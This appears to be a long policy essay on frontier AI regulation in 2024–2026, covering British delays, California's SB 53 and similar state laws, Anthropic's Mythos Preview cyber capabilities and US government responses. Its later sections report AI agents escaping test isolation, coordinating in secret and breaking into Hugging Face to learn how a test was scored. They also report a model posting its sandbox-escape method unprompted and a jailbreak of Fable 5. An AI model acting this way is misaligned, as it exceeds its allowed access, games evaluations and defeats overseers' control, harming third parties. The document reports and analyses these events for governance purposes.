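| February 2025 | Ministers hold back the short bill | Alignment with Washington; fear of putting off companies | United States; competitiveness |
| June 2025 | A broader bill replaces it | Copyright to be settled in the same law | Wider bill |
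| May 2026 | No AI bill in the King's Speech | Narayan, in July: the institute already has access | Voluntary access |
| December 2026 | Reynolds rules out a law | Possible loss of frontier models; one country cannot act alone | United States |

Immature evidence was an official reason for the delay from October 2023 until the Conservatives lost power, a little over 8 of the 37 months to December 2026, or just over a fifth. Ministers also cited innovation during that time. A more generous count would include the five months from July 2026, when Narayan and the spokesperson were talking about a law that might become necessary as AI advanced, and would raise the share to about a third.

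Labour's pledge is also a rough test of how much the premature-regulation argument mattered. If doubts about the evidence had been the main obstacle, a government that promised a law without waiting for more evidence should have passed one. Instead, Labour delayed a bill whose purpose was testing, and ministers opposed it more firmly a week after their own experts gave a warning.

The argument may have contributed indirectly to the delay, because DSIT did not name a finding or a date that would oblige ministers to introduce a bill. Later ministers could therefore replace one reason for waiting with another without breaking a public promise. Reynolds's claim that one country cannot act alone also resembles Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge to pause, except that Anthropic looked to governments to act and Britain is looking to other governments.

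Dean Ball expected policymakers to respond within 6 to 18 months of seeing a serious danger. In Britain, Labour had a manifesto pledge, a large majority and a short bill in mind, but 29 months after taking office it had not introduced a bill. This isn't an exact test of Ball's estimate, since nobody had demonstrated a catastrophic capability when Labour took office.

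## State transparency laws as a middle course

While British ministers were delaying their bill, three American states passed laws on frontier models. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but set no safety standards. The disclosures are meant to give legislators evidence if they later write stricter rules. This approach follows the milder version of the premature-regulation argument, which favors requiring disclosure first and setting standards later.

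Supporters of SB 53 valued it for that reason. Fortune (2025) reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would help everyone have "better data" about AI systems and the companies that build them. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the same feature but warns that the law's value will depend on how well the state carries it out.

### The California report

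When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three experts for advice on governing AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment. Li and Rishi Bommasani, the lead writer of their report, were both among the seventeen researchers who in 2024 wanted strong evidence before governments adopted any highly committal policy.

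In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took no position on any bill, but they argued that evidence includes predictions, simulations and comparisons with past technologies, as well as harm that has already happened. They pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do extensive harm. They also found that the evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown between their March 2025 draft and the final version in June.

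They still called that evidence inconclusive, so they recommended policies that would produce more of it. Developers would publish information about their safety practices, outside evaluators would get legal protection for their research, and a reporting system would collect reports of harms that appear after release.

Bommasani and colleagues' main example on timing is the internet. Its designers built it for a small, trusted community, and researchers were warning about weak security by the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student released the Morris worm, a program that compromised 5 to 10 percent of all connected machines within a day. A court convicted him, but the weaknesses remained, and by 2002 they were effectively locked in. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely". They are uncertain whether the people who fear the most extreme risks from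 AI are right, but say that if they are, inaction now would be extremely harmful.

The example also counts against the expectation that governments will act on a warning. The worm publicly demonstrated the danger and made the newspapers, but policymakers responded to the incident without reforming the system. A duty to publish safety plans would not have fixed the internet's design either. The case supports early action more clearly than it supports disclosure.

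### What the three laws require

In July 2025 Senator Wiener rewrote SB 53 based on the group's recommendations (Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as SB 1047. Developers of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the most extensive duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule (Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*).

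Any developer above the computing threshold must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. It also requires the state's technology department to recommend updates every year, according to the Governor of California (2025).

Developers write their own frameworks, but the Attorney General can penalise a large developer for breaking the one it has published. This gives a voluntary promise some legal force for as long as the company keeps it in the framework. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is no more than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a first violation would have been at least $10 million.

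Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, with amendments that brought it closer to SB 53 (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes it as the only American law that requires independent audits of AI developers' safety practices.

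The table draws mainly on *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Required | Optional | Optional | Required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
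| Shorter deadline for imminent danger | None | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

SB 53's largest omission is the ban in SB 1047 on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions".

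Legislators also removed other provisions during the negotiations. Wiener added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025, but the legislature took it out before the final vote. New York's legislators dropped their own evaluation requirement after fierce opposition. According to an analysis by the California Assembly's privacy committee (2025), other late changes to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, made the summaries about internal models confidential, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm.

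Newsom vetoed SB 1047 mainly because it covered only the largest models. SB 53 keeps the same computing threshold and adds a revenue test, so his objection applies at least as strongly to the law he signed. CSIS found only three models above the threshold in public estimates from May 2026, all made by OpenAI or xAI. Outsiders can often only estimate how much computing a developer used, so the public can't easily tell which developers these laws cover.

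### Ball's argument from lock-in

Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047 and later joined OpenAI, supported SB 53. He explained both positions to 80,000 Hours in 2025. He worried in general that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that a rule chosen in ignorance keeps shaping events long after people understand the problem better.

He gave the example of openly released models. If many people can build and run powerful AI, a few companies are less likely to dominate, and an early rule that discouraged open release could remove that protection. But he was also willing to believe that open release is a terrible idea, and he thought nobody yet knew enough about the technology or its economics to settle the matter in law.

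A second example was models that can learn new skills while they work. Developers might achieve this by giving a model a very long working memory, which would not change much about how to govern it. Or the model might keep updating its own weights, which would create different risks and need different rules. Ball also expected advanced AI to change government itself, and saw little sense in extending ageing institutions to govern AI.

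Ball made an exception for well-defined threats. Mathematicians are almost certain that a powerful enough quantum computer could break today's encryption, so governments are right to adopt new encryption standards before anyone builds one. He thought defences against biological and cyber attacks deserved similar preparation. This is a large exception, since both kinds of attack were among the main dangers that SB 1047 addressed. But Ball was talking about strengthening society's defences, not about regulating the models.

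The state laws provide some evidence for his worry about lock-in. The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order. The federal government has since rescinded the order, but CSIS found that most state bills still use its number. Ball tried and failed to keep the threshold out of SB 53, and predicted that "we'll kick ourselves" for using it.

### How far his change of mind fits with waiting

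Ball said that the final amendments to SB 1047, in August 2024, had left him only moderately opposed to the bill. Within about a month OpenAI released o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. After using it, he concluded that superhuman coding, or at least superhuman mathematics, was near. He also credited better understanding between the two camps for his change in position. After the veto, he and Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who had defended SB 1047, proposed transparency measures as common ground in an article carried by the Foundation for American Innovation.

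His support for SB 53 was consistent with waiting for evidence, because new evidence had changed his mind and the law cost little. He told 80,000 Hours that governments could do "small things now" but not ambitious ones.

But o1-preview had shown how fast models were improving, not that a model could cause a catastrophe, which was the evidence Ball had asked for in 2024. Once he accepted a forecast as sufficient grounds for a modest law, the dispute became what counts as modest. An audit burdens a developer far less than a pause, and he might reasonably have accepted mandatory audits on the same evidence. His distinction also leaves open what would justify the ambitious steps.

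The dates support his view of governments. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and SB 53 took effect nearly 16 months later, within the 6 to 18 months he had expected policymakers to need. However, the law requires disclosure rather than limiting the danger.

### What the first year revealed

California's new law, SB 53, had its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The law did not require OpenAI to report the incident. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

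The reason is the law's definition of a critical safety incident. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the definition mostly covers events that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. It also covers some dangerous deception by a model, but not during an evaluation designed to bring that behaviour out. A model that breaks into another company's servers without hurting anyone can therefore fall outside the definition. The reporting duty resembles the accident trigger in the 2004 spaceflight law, but without that law's provision for near misses.

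The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts soon afterwards, and that none of them triggered the law either. The public learned of these incidents because companies chose to reveal them. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems itself and announced it before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own test. Legislators wanted mandatory reporting because they did not trust voluntary disclosure to be complete. Voluntary disclosure nevertheless produced the most important evidence in the law's first year, though nobody knows how many incidents other developers kept to themselves.

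Outsiders cannot count the reports developers have filed, because the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services and the California Legislature exempted them from public-records requests. The office must publish anonymised totals starting in 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

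Twelve companies had safety frameworks by early 2026, but it is hard to credit the law with many of them. In *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature acknowledged that the major developers had started publishing frameworks voluntarily, and wanted reporting to be consistent and sufficient. The law lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned such promises.

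The other gap is verification. Developers send California their own accounts of their risks, and no outside auditor has to check them. Independent investigators did study the Hugging Face attack, but only because OpenAI let them in. Mission Local reports that they agreed to examine an 18-day period and not to assess whether the company's safeguards had worked. An auditor with a legal right of access would not have to accept such terms.

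The Carnegie Endowment's study of the law's first year, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), is more hopeful. It describes SB 53 as a way to ease the evidence dilemma, because the law lets companies design their own safety practices and gives the state a means of checking their claims. Ziosi and colleagues call it "a critical first step" that should not be "the final chapter". California still needs better ways to evaluate models, fuller information about serious incidents and an answer to AI that automates AI research. The first two are close to the whole purpose of a transparency law, so even sympathetic experts think SB 53 has not yet achieved its main aim.

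### Replacing binding rules or preparing them

Critics fear that legislators who pass a disclosure law will feel they have dealt with a danger, and so won't pass a rule that would reduce it. The California report gives the example of the first American regulation of tobacco, which in 1966 required one line on each packet stating that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had lobbied for it in place of a stronger warning, and weak federal rules then overrode tougher state ones. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that transparency is necessary but not sufficient, and that someone independent must verify companies' claims.

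The reply is that disclosure comes first because nobody can yet write good standards. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for technology that changes faster than detailed rules can keep up. California began to take a next step in the autumn of 2026.

In September Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). He had recently signed two laws to create a supply of qualified auditors. On 18 November his administration recommended that the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing during training and after release, and be able to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model (Governor of California's *Governor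 Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). CSIS, whose analysis covered events through June, had found that shutdown requirements were losing support. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026)).

So the first law did not prevent a second attempt. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 and declined to endorse SB 53, asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic had backed SB 53, and Amodei thinks transparency is no longer enough. But the governor's office justified its proposals by citing dozens of recent incidents of a kind that SB 53 had failed to capture. The law's contribution was mostly institutional. It assigned an agency to receive reports and required the state to review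 its rules every year.

The sequence also took time. A bill introduced in January 2027 would probably take effect in January 2028 under California's usual calendar, a little over 17 months after OpenAI's disclosure and just within Ball's 18 months. SB 1047 would have required outside audits from January 2026, so the cautious route would have delayed them by about two years. A former OpenAI employee gave Mission Local the same estimate for state AI policy as a whole. Nobody can say whether audits would have prevented the breakouts. Zoe Lofgren told the site she did not regret opposing SB 1047.

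Whether disclosure laws lead to stricter rules may depend on which legislature can amend them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) notes that California's legislature passes hundreds of substantive bills a year, so it can revise a law that becomes outdated. Congress passes far fewer. If it copied SB 53 and barred the states from going further, a law designed as a first step could become the upper limit on regulation, as the tobacco warning did.

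## The cyber risks of 2026 and the government response

Dean Ball wanted binding rules to wait for a clearer demonstration that AI could cause a catastrophe, and he expected policymakers to respond within 6 to 18 months of seeing a serious danger. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would not sell it to the public. Its abilities came closer than any biology test to the evidence Ball had asked for, because a model can do most of the work of breaking into a computer network itself, while a person with a laboratory would still have to act on its answers to virology questions.

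### What Mythos Preview could do

*Project Glasswing* (2026), which set out Anthropic's plan for its Mythos Preview model, reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security. The model found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance, and worked out how to exploit many of them.

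Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its technical report on Mythos Preview, reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then turned that task into a formal test, in which Mythos Preview picked out the most useful flaws and built working attacks very reliably. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so it overstates how easily the model could attack a real user.

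Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of Mythos Preview, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded on 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

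The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the tests did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself once it had access to the network, and that nobody could yet say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

Whether this was the demonstration Ball wanted depends partly on what counts as a catastrophe. Mythos Preview closely matches one of the tripwires Karnofsky proposed in 2024, a model that greatly speeds up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software flaws. Anthropic warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe" if such abilities spread. When it gave more partners access, it estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Yet the system card concluded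 that catastrophic risks remained low. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and the conclusion covers only the dangers listed in its policy.

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports figures from the security firm VulnCheck, which attributes most of the surge to AI. The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4 percent, so the number they exploited also roughly doubled. A sceptic can still point out that attackers' success rate did not rise.

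### How much warning earlier models gave

AISI had been tracking the trend since 2023. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) measures models by the length of the tasks they can finish, based on how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends.

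AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Eight hours is 30 times as long, or nearly five doublings, which would take about 23 months at the February rate. An official who relied on that trend would have expected models to handle eight-hour tasks in the summer of 2027. Mythos Preview, announced a little over six months after Sonnet 4.5, finished all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. This rough comparison exaggerates the surprise, because Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at hacking at the time and six tasks are a small sample.

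The trend was therefore a real warning, but its timing was off. The actual advance was close to the kind of sudden leap that Ball had considered the most plausible part of his opponents' case, using cyberattacks as an example.

AISI's test also became less informative when officials most needed it. The test's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and the newest models fail so rarely that AISI can't tell how much further their abilities extend. AISI could measure them at all only by limiting how much text they could process on each task. Abilities also differ between versions of the same model. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which the earlier version had never completed, in 3 of 10.

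### A danger outside Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. It had first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems, a step it had never taken before. That same day it brought in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which left out cyber operations.

The system card assessed Mythos Preview against the policy's four thresholds, which covered help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which replaced version 3.3 on 8 July, has the same four. So the company's published thresholds did not cover the ability that worried it most, either when it withheld the model or three months later. According to a footnote in the system card, the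 decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought it "should be alarming" that Anthropic's policy had not picked up the danger. In *Claude Mythos The System Card* (2026), he found it remarkable that Anthropic had left cyber out when it already knew about the model, but he was somewhat reassured that the company did the sensible thing without being told to. A reader replied that Anthropic might have moved the subject on purpose so that Project Glasswing would deal with it. Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, had included two cyber abilities among his six tripwires in 2024, so he had already thought of covering cyber.

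Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law. Its definition of a catastrophe includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage, which a large cyberattack could do. In this case, the legal definition was broader than the company's voluntary one.

The episode is awkward for the premise that if-then commitments are enough while governments wait. Anthropic's restraint was real, but it came from its managers' judgement and no commitment required it. A commitment is supposed to remain in force even when managers judge differently.

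### Restricting the model

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The terms allowed them to use it only for cybersecurity. The company promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It monitored the partners' use for signs of attacks but did not block their requests, because defenders need to do many of the same things as attackers.

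The purpose was to give defenders time to repair the flaws before other models could find them, but repairs have been slow. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that the company had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4 percent of the total had been marked as fixed. Anthropic can find flaws much faster than volunteers and software companies can repair them, so a head start of a few months protects less than it might seem to.

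The restriction on this class of model was also brief. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes Anthropic's Fable 5 as a Mythos-class model. By 12 June Anthropic had released it to the general public, with filters that block dangerous cyber requests. Less than ten weeks earlier, the company had judged such abilities too risky for general release. Anthropic argued that the filters had changed the risk, and that testers had spent thousands of hours on them without finding a universal way around them.

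### The executive's record, April to December

In its 7 April announcement, Anthropic mentioned "ongoing discussions" with US government officials about the model's offensive and defensive capabilities. The company's launch partners included JPMorganChase, so at least one of the largest banks could check its own systems from the start. These contacts imposed no duties on anyone.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order. According to Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, it called for a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test the cyber abilities of frontier models before release. An executive order of this kind directs federal agencies, and developers could decline to take part. Bullock still considers it a remarkable reversal. The administration had spent months dismissing national security worries about AI, and now officials were considering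 a compulsory licence for frontier models, similar to the approval a new medicine needs.

The first binding act came ten days later. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that on 12 June the government ordered the company to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order cited national security authorities and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

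The Commerce Department issued the directive under its export control powers. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so such an order can apply within a company's own offices. Anthropic couldn't readily separate foreign users from American ones, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

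The letter didn't explain the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, but the government gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow one. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, which turned up a few minor flaws that were already known, and said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It had also reviewed a report that it believed had led to the order, and said that the ability shown there was widely available, including from GPT-5.5. Anthropic obeyed the order but argued that the same standard, applied to every company, would stop almost all new releases.

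Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access. The order did not lead to a lasting ban on models of this kind. By October the company was offering Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted security professionals, and in November the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked a later public model, Claude Fable 5.2, first overall.

In July, soon after the argument over Fable 5, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated with OpenAI's permission. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed were isolated had been communicating with one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

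This was a different danger from the one that worried officials in June. The developer's own systems had acted outside its control, without anyone misusing a model or getting around its filters. The developer was still testing the model involved, so a rule about public releases would not have applied. Anthropic's system card had described a milder warning from a test in the spring, when an early version of Mythos Preview broke out of a closed environment as instructed, then posted details of its method on public websites without being told to.

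Other developers soon disclosed containment failures, and so did AISI, whose job includes testing for them. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) held an event in Washington policy circles about the incidents on 24 August. Mackenzie Arnold, who directs its US policy work, said there that "voluntary reports from AI companies have proven insufficient". He wanted compulsory reporting, powers to investigate and a government able to respond, all in place before the next major incident.

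The federal government imposed no binding rule in response. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A court might eventually make OpenAI pay, but only for harm that has already happened.

OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Like Anthropic's delay in November, the pause shows that a leading developer will sometimes slow its own work for safety. The pause lasted 11 days, and OpenAI alone decided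 when it had done enough to start again.

On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the Accord as a set of voluntary commitments. Two weeks later the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), a comment on a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" from the White House and some of the leading companies. Londono also calls the Joint Commitment voluntary and sees it as a path towards an industry that regulates itself. He thinks it is in many ways a positive step but leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

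On 3 December, the White House set deadlines for the Accord. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but the commitments are still voluntary.

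| Date in 2026 | Act | Time since 7 April | Binding on developers? | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 7 April | Talks between Anthropic and officials | None | No | None needed |
| 2 June | Executive order on testing before release | 8 weeks | No, only on agencies | President's authority over agencies |
| 12 June | Suspension of foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Just over 2 months | Yes, on Anthropic alone | Export controls |
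| 29 September | Accord on Super Intelligence | Nearly 6 months | No | Companies' consent |
| 3 December | Deadlines for safety teams, auditors and standards | Nearly 8 months | No | Companies' consent |

### Counting the months

The first binding act came 66 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and 108 days after its staff began using the model. Both periods are well below the lower end of Ball's range. The announcement is a fairer starting point than April 2025, when a model first completed an expert-level exercise in AISI's tests, because a single success on an exercise hardly demonstrates potential catastrophe. Counting from April 2025 gives about 14 months, which is still within Ball's range.

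The June order, however, applied only to two models from one company. It didn't specify what would make a model safe to release, so it wasn't a rule that other developers could comply with or learn from. Ball's 18 months for a rule that binds every frontier developer don't end until 7 October 2027. By early December 2026, eight months in, Congress was still considering bills. Illinois did enact compulsory audits on 6 July, but Amodei dates Anthropic's support for that law to early 2026, so Mythos Preview probably had little influence on it.

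The months matter because other developers catch up. Restrictions on Anthropic or OpenAI protect people only until someone else offers the same ability without restrictions. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and a determined user can remove any restrictions it has. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (16 October 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that such models trailed the best closed ones by six to seven months in cyber ability. Six to seven months before that estimate was mid-March to mid-April, when Mythos Preview was announced.

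By that estimate, models that anyone could download were reaching roughly the level of Mythos Preview in the autumn of 2026. The true date may be later, since the gap is an average and may be longer for a model so far above the trend. The gap may also shrink. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated that in early December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only about three months behind the best public models in general ability.

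Ball's range looks much less safe given these figures. A government that needed six months to respond would finish as the open models arrived, and one that needed 18 months would leave the ability freely available for about a year before any rule took effect. Ball had expected pressure from investors and concern for reputation to keep companies such as Meta and Mistral from openly releasing a catastrophic model. He may still be right about them, but the developer closest behind is Chinese, and neither the Accord nor an American statute would bind it.

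Early American rules could not have stopped a Chinese release, which weakens the case for them. But if a law had already required developers to share dangerous findings with the government and the makers of critical software, defenders might have started repairs in February, when Anthropic's staff first used the model. Six extra weeks is not much, although it is about a fifth of a seven-month lag.

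### A fast order and a missing rule

The government's order of 12 June supported Ball's prediction. Unlike in his pandemic example, the government acted on a warning, before anyone was hurt, and it acted against one of the country's most valuable AI companies. The order is evidence against the claim that governments can't move quickly on AI.

Bullock accepts that the order may have been justified, depending on how serious the jailbreak was. He objects that the government was apparently caught by surprise and used powers not designed for AI, which may not have been lawful in this case and gave the company no due process. He had argued earlier, with Christoph Winter, that an unprepared government would regulate more harshly, so the episode suits his thesis. The details of the letter come from Anthropic, which had a great deal to lose, but the order's terms support his criticism even without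 those details.

Export controls restrict access by nationality, but an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. The order protected the public from such a criminal only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality and had to cut off everyone, including defenders who used the models to find flaws in their own systems. A company with better identity checks could have complied fully, and the danger from American users would have remained.

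OpenAI received no such order, although in AISI's tests its GPT-5.5 finished the simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, as often as the first version of Mythos Preview. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were later models and may have been more capable, but a rule based on ability would at least have applied the same test to both companies.

The government also had information about Fable 5. Anthropic says that US officials helped test the model's filters in the weeks before release. This voluntary arrangement gave them a chance to object, but they had no ordinary power to act on an objection. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) recounts that on 11 June, the day before the order, Amodei published an essay calling for compulsory third-party testing and a government power to block unsafe models. In its statement the next day, Anthropic repeated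 that the government should have such a power, under a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts".

A conditional law could have supplied that process by naming the ability that triggers a restriction, the official who decides, and what a developer must do to put its model back on sale. SB 1047 had listed cyberattacks on critical infrastructure among its critical harms, so legislators could have written cyber risk into a trigger two years earlier. They might also have missed it, as Anthropic did. The company already had an early version of the model when it wrote its list of thresholds, and the list still didn't cover what that model did best.

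## The federal bills of 2026 and what would trigger them

A conditional law needs a trigger written in advance, and in 2026 members of Congress began to write some. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published the day before the government's June order against Fable 5, Amodei explained why someone who had wanted to wait might now stop waiting. He defended the earlier delay, said it was over, and advised similar patience about the step after that.

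### Amodei's defence of the first wait

Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help to make biological weapons or escape human control, but was less sure what exact form the dangers would take, how to test for them or how to reduce them. He thinks a law written then would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the most serious risks.

His evidence is Anthropic's voluntary policy. If the company gives itself a rigid list of safety requirements for future models, he says, the unimportant ones can easily take up 95 percent of the effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing from the list. A statute is much harder to rewrite than a company policy, so Anthropic supported transparency laws first.

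This defence is only partly convincing. Amodei now wants compulsory tests for cyber risks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. SB 1047 covered the first three in August 2024, and Karnofsky included the fourth among his tripwires that year, so people had identified the kinds of danger in time. They lacked good tests and settled safeguards. That was a reason to postpone detailed requirements, but it doesn't justify leaving governments without the power to stop a dangerous release.

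Because of Claude Mythos Preview, he changed his mind about what to ask for. He writes that the risks are "clearly here" and that governments should move beyond transparency to binding rules, modelled on how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Every model above a threshold of computing power would have to undergo outside testing. The government could block a release only because of the four dangers, with protections against political favouritism. Developers would also have to secure their models' weights and report serious incidents promptly. Anthropic published a legislative proposal along these lines and promised to put substantial money behind it.

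*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, the week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders.

### The same advice about the next step

Amodei thinks the strongest systems may, perhaps soon, resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft and need harsher rules. He gives the example of severe biological risks, because attackers would have a strong advantage over defenders. But he adds, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves." He would write rules for the dangers now emerging and lay the foundations for a faster response to later ones.

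There is a good case for this order, because harsh rules are a greater burden than testing and mistakes about them do more harm. Amodei did say the first wait was over, and he asked for a law that would bind his own company.

But he also worries that governments' early actions are at least a year behind AI's progress. That lag is partly a result of the first wait, and a second wait on the same terms could do as much damage or more, since he expects the risks to compound quickly. He names no test result or date that would show the harsher rules were due. Laying foundations could solve this if the first law included the later steps and specified what would trigger them, but the elements he lists in June include no such mechanism.

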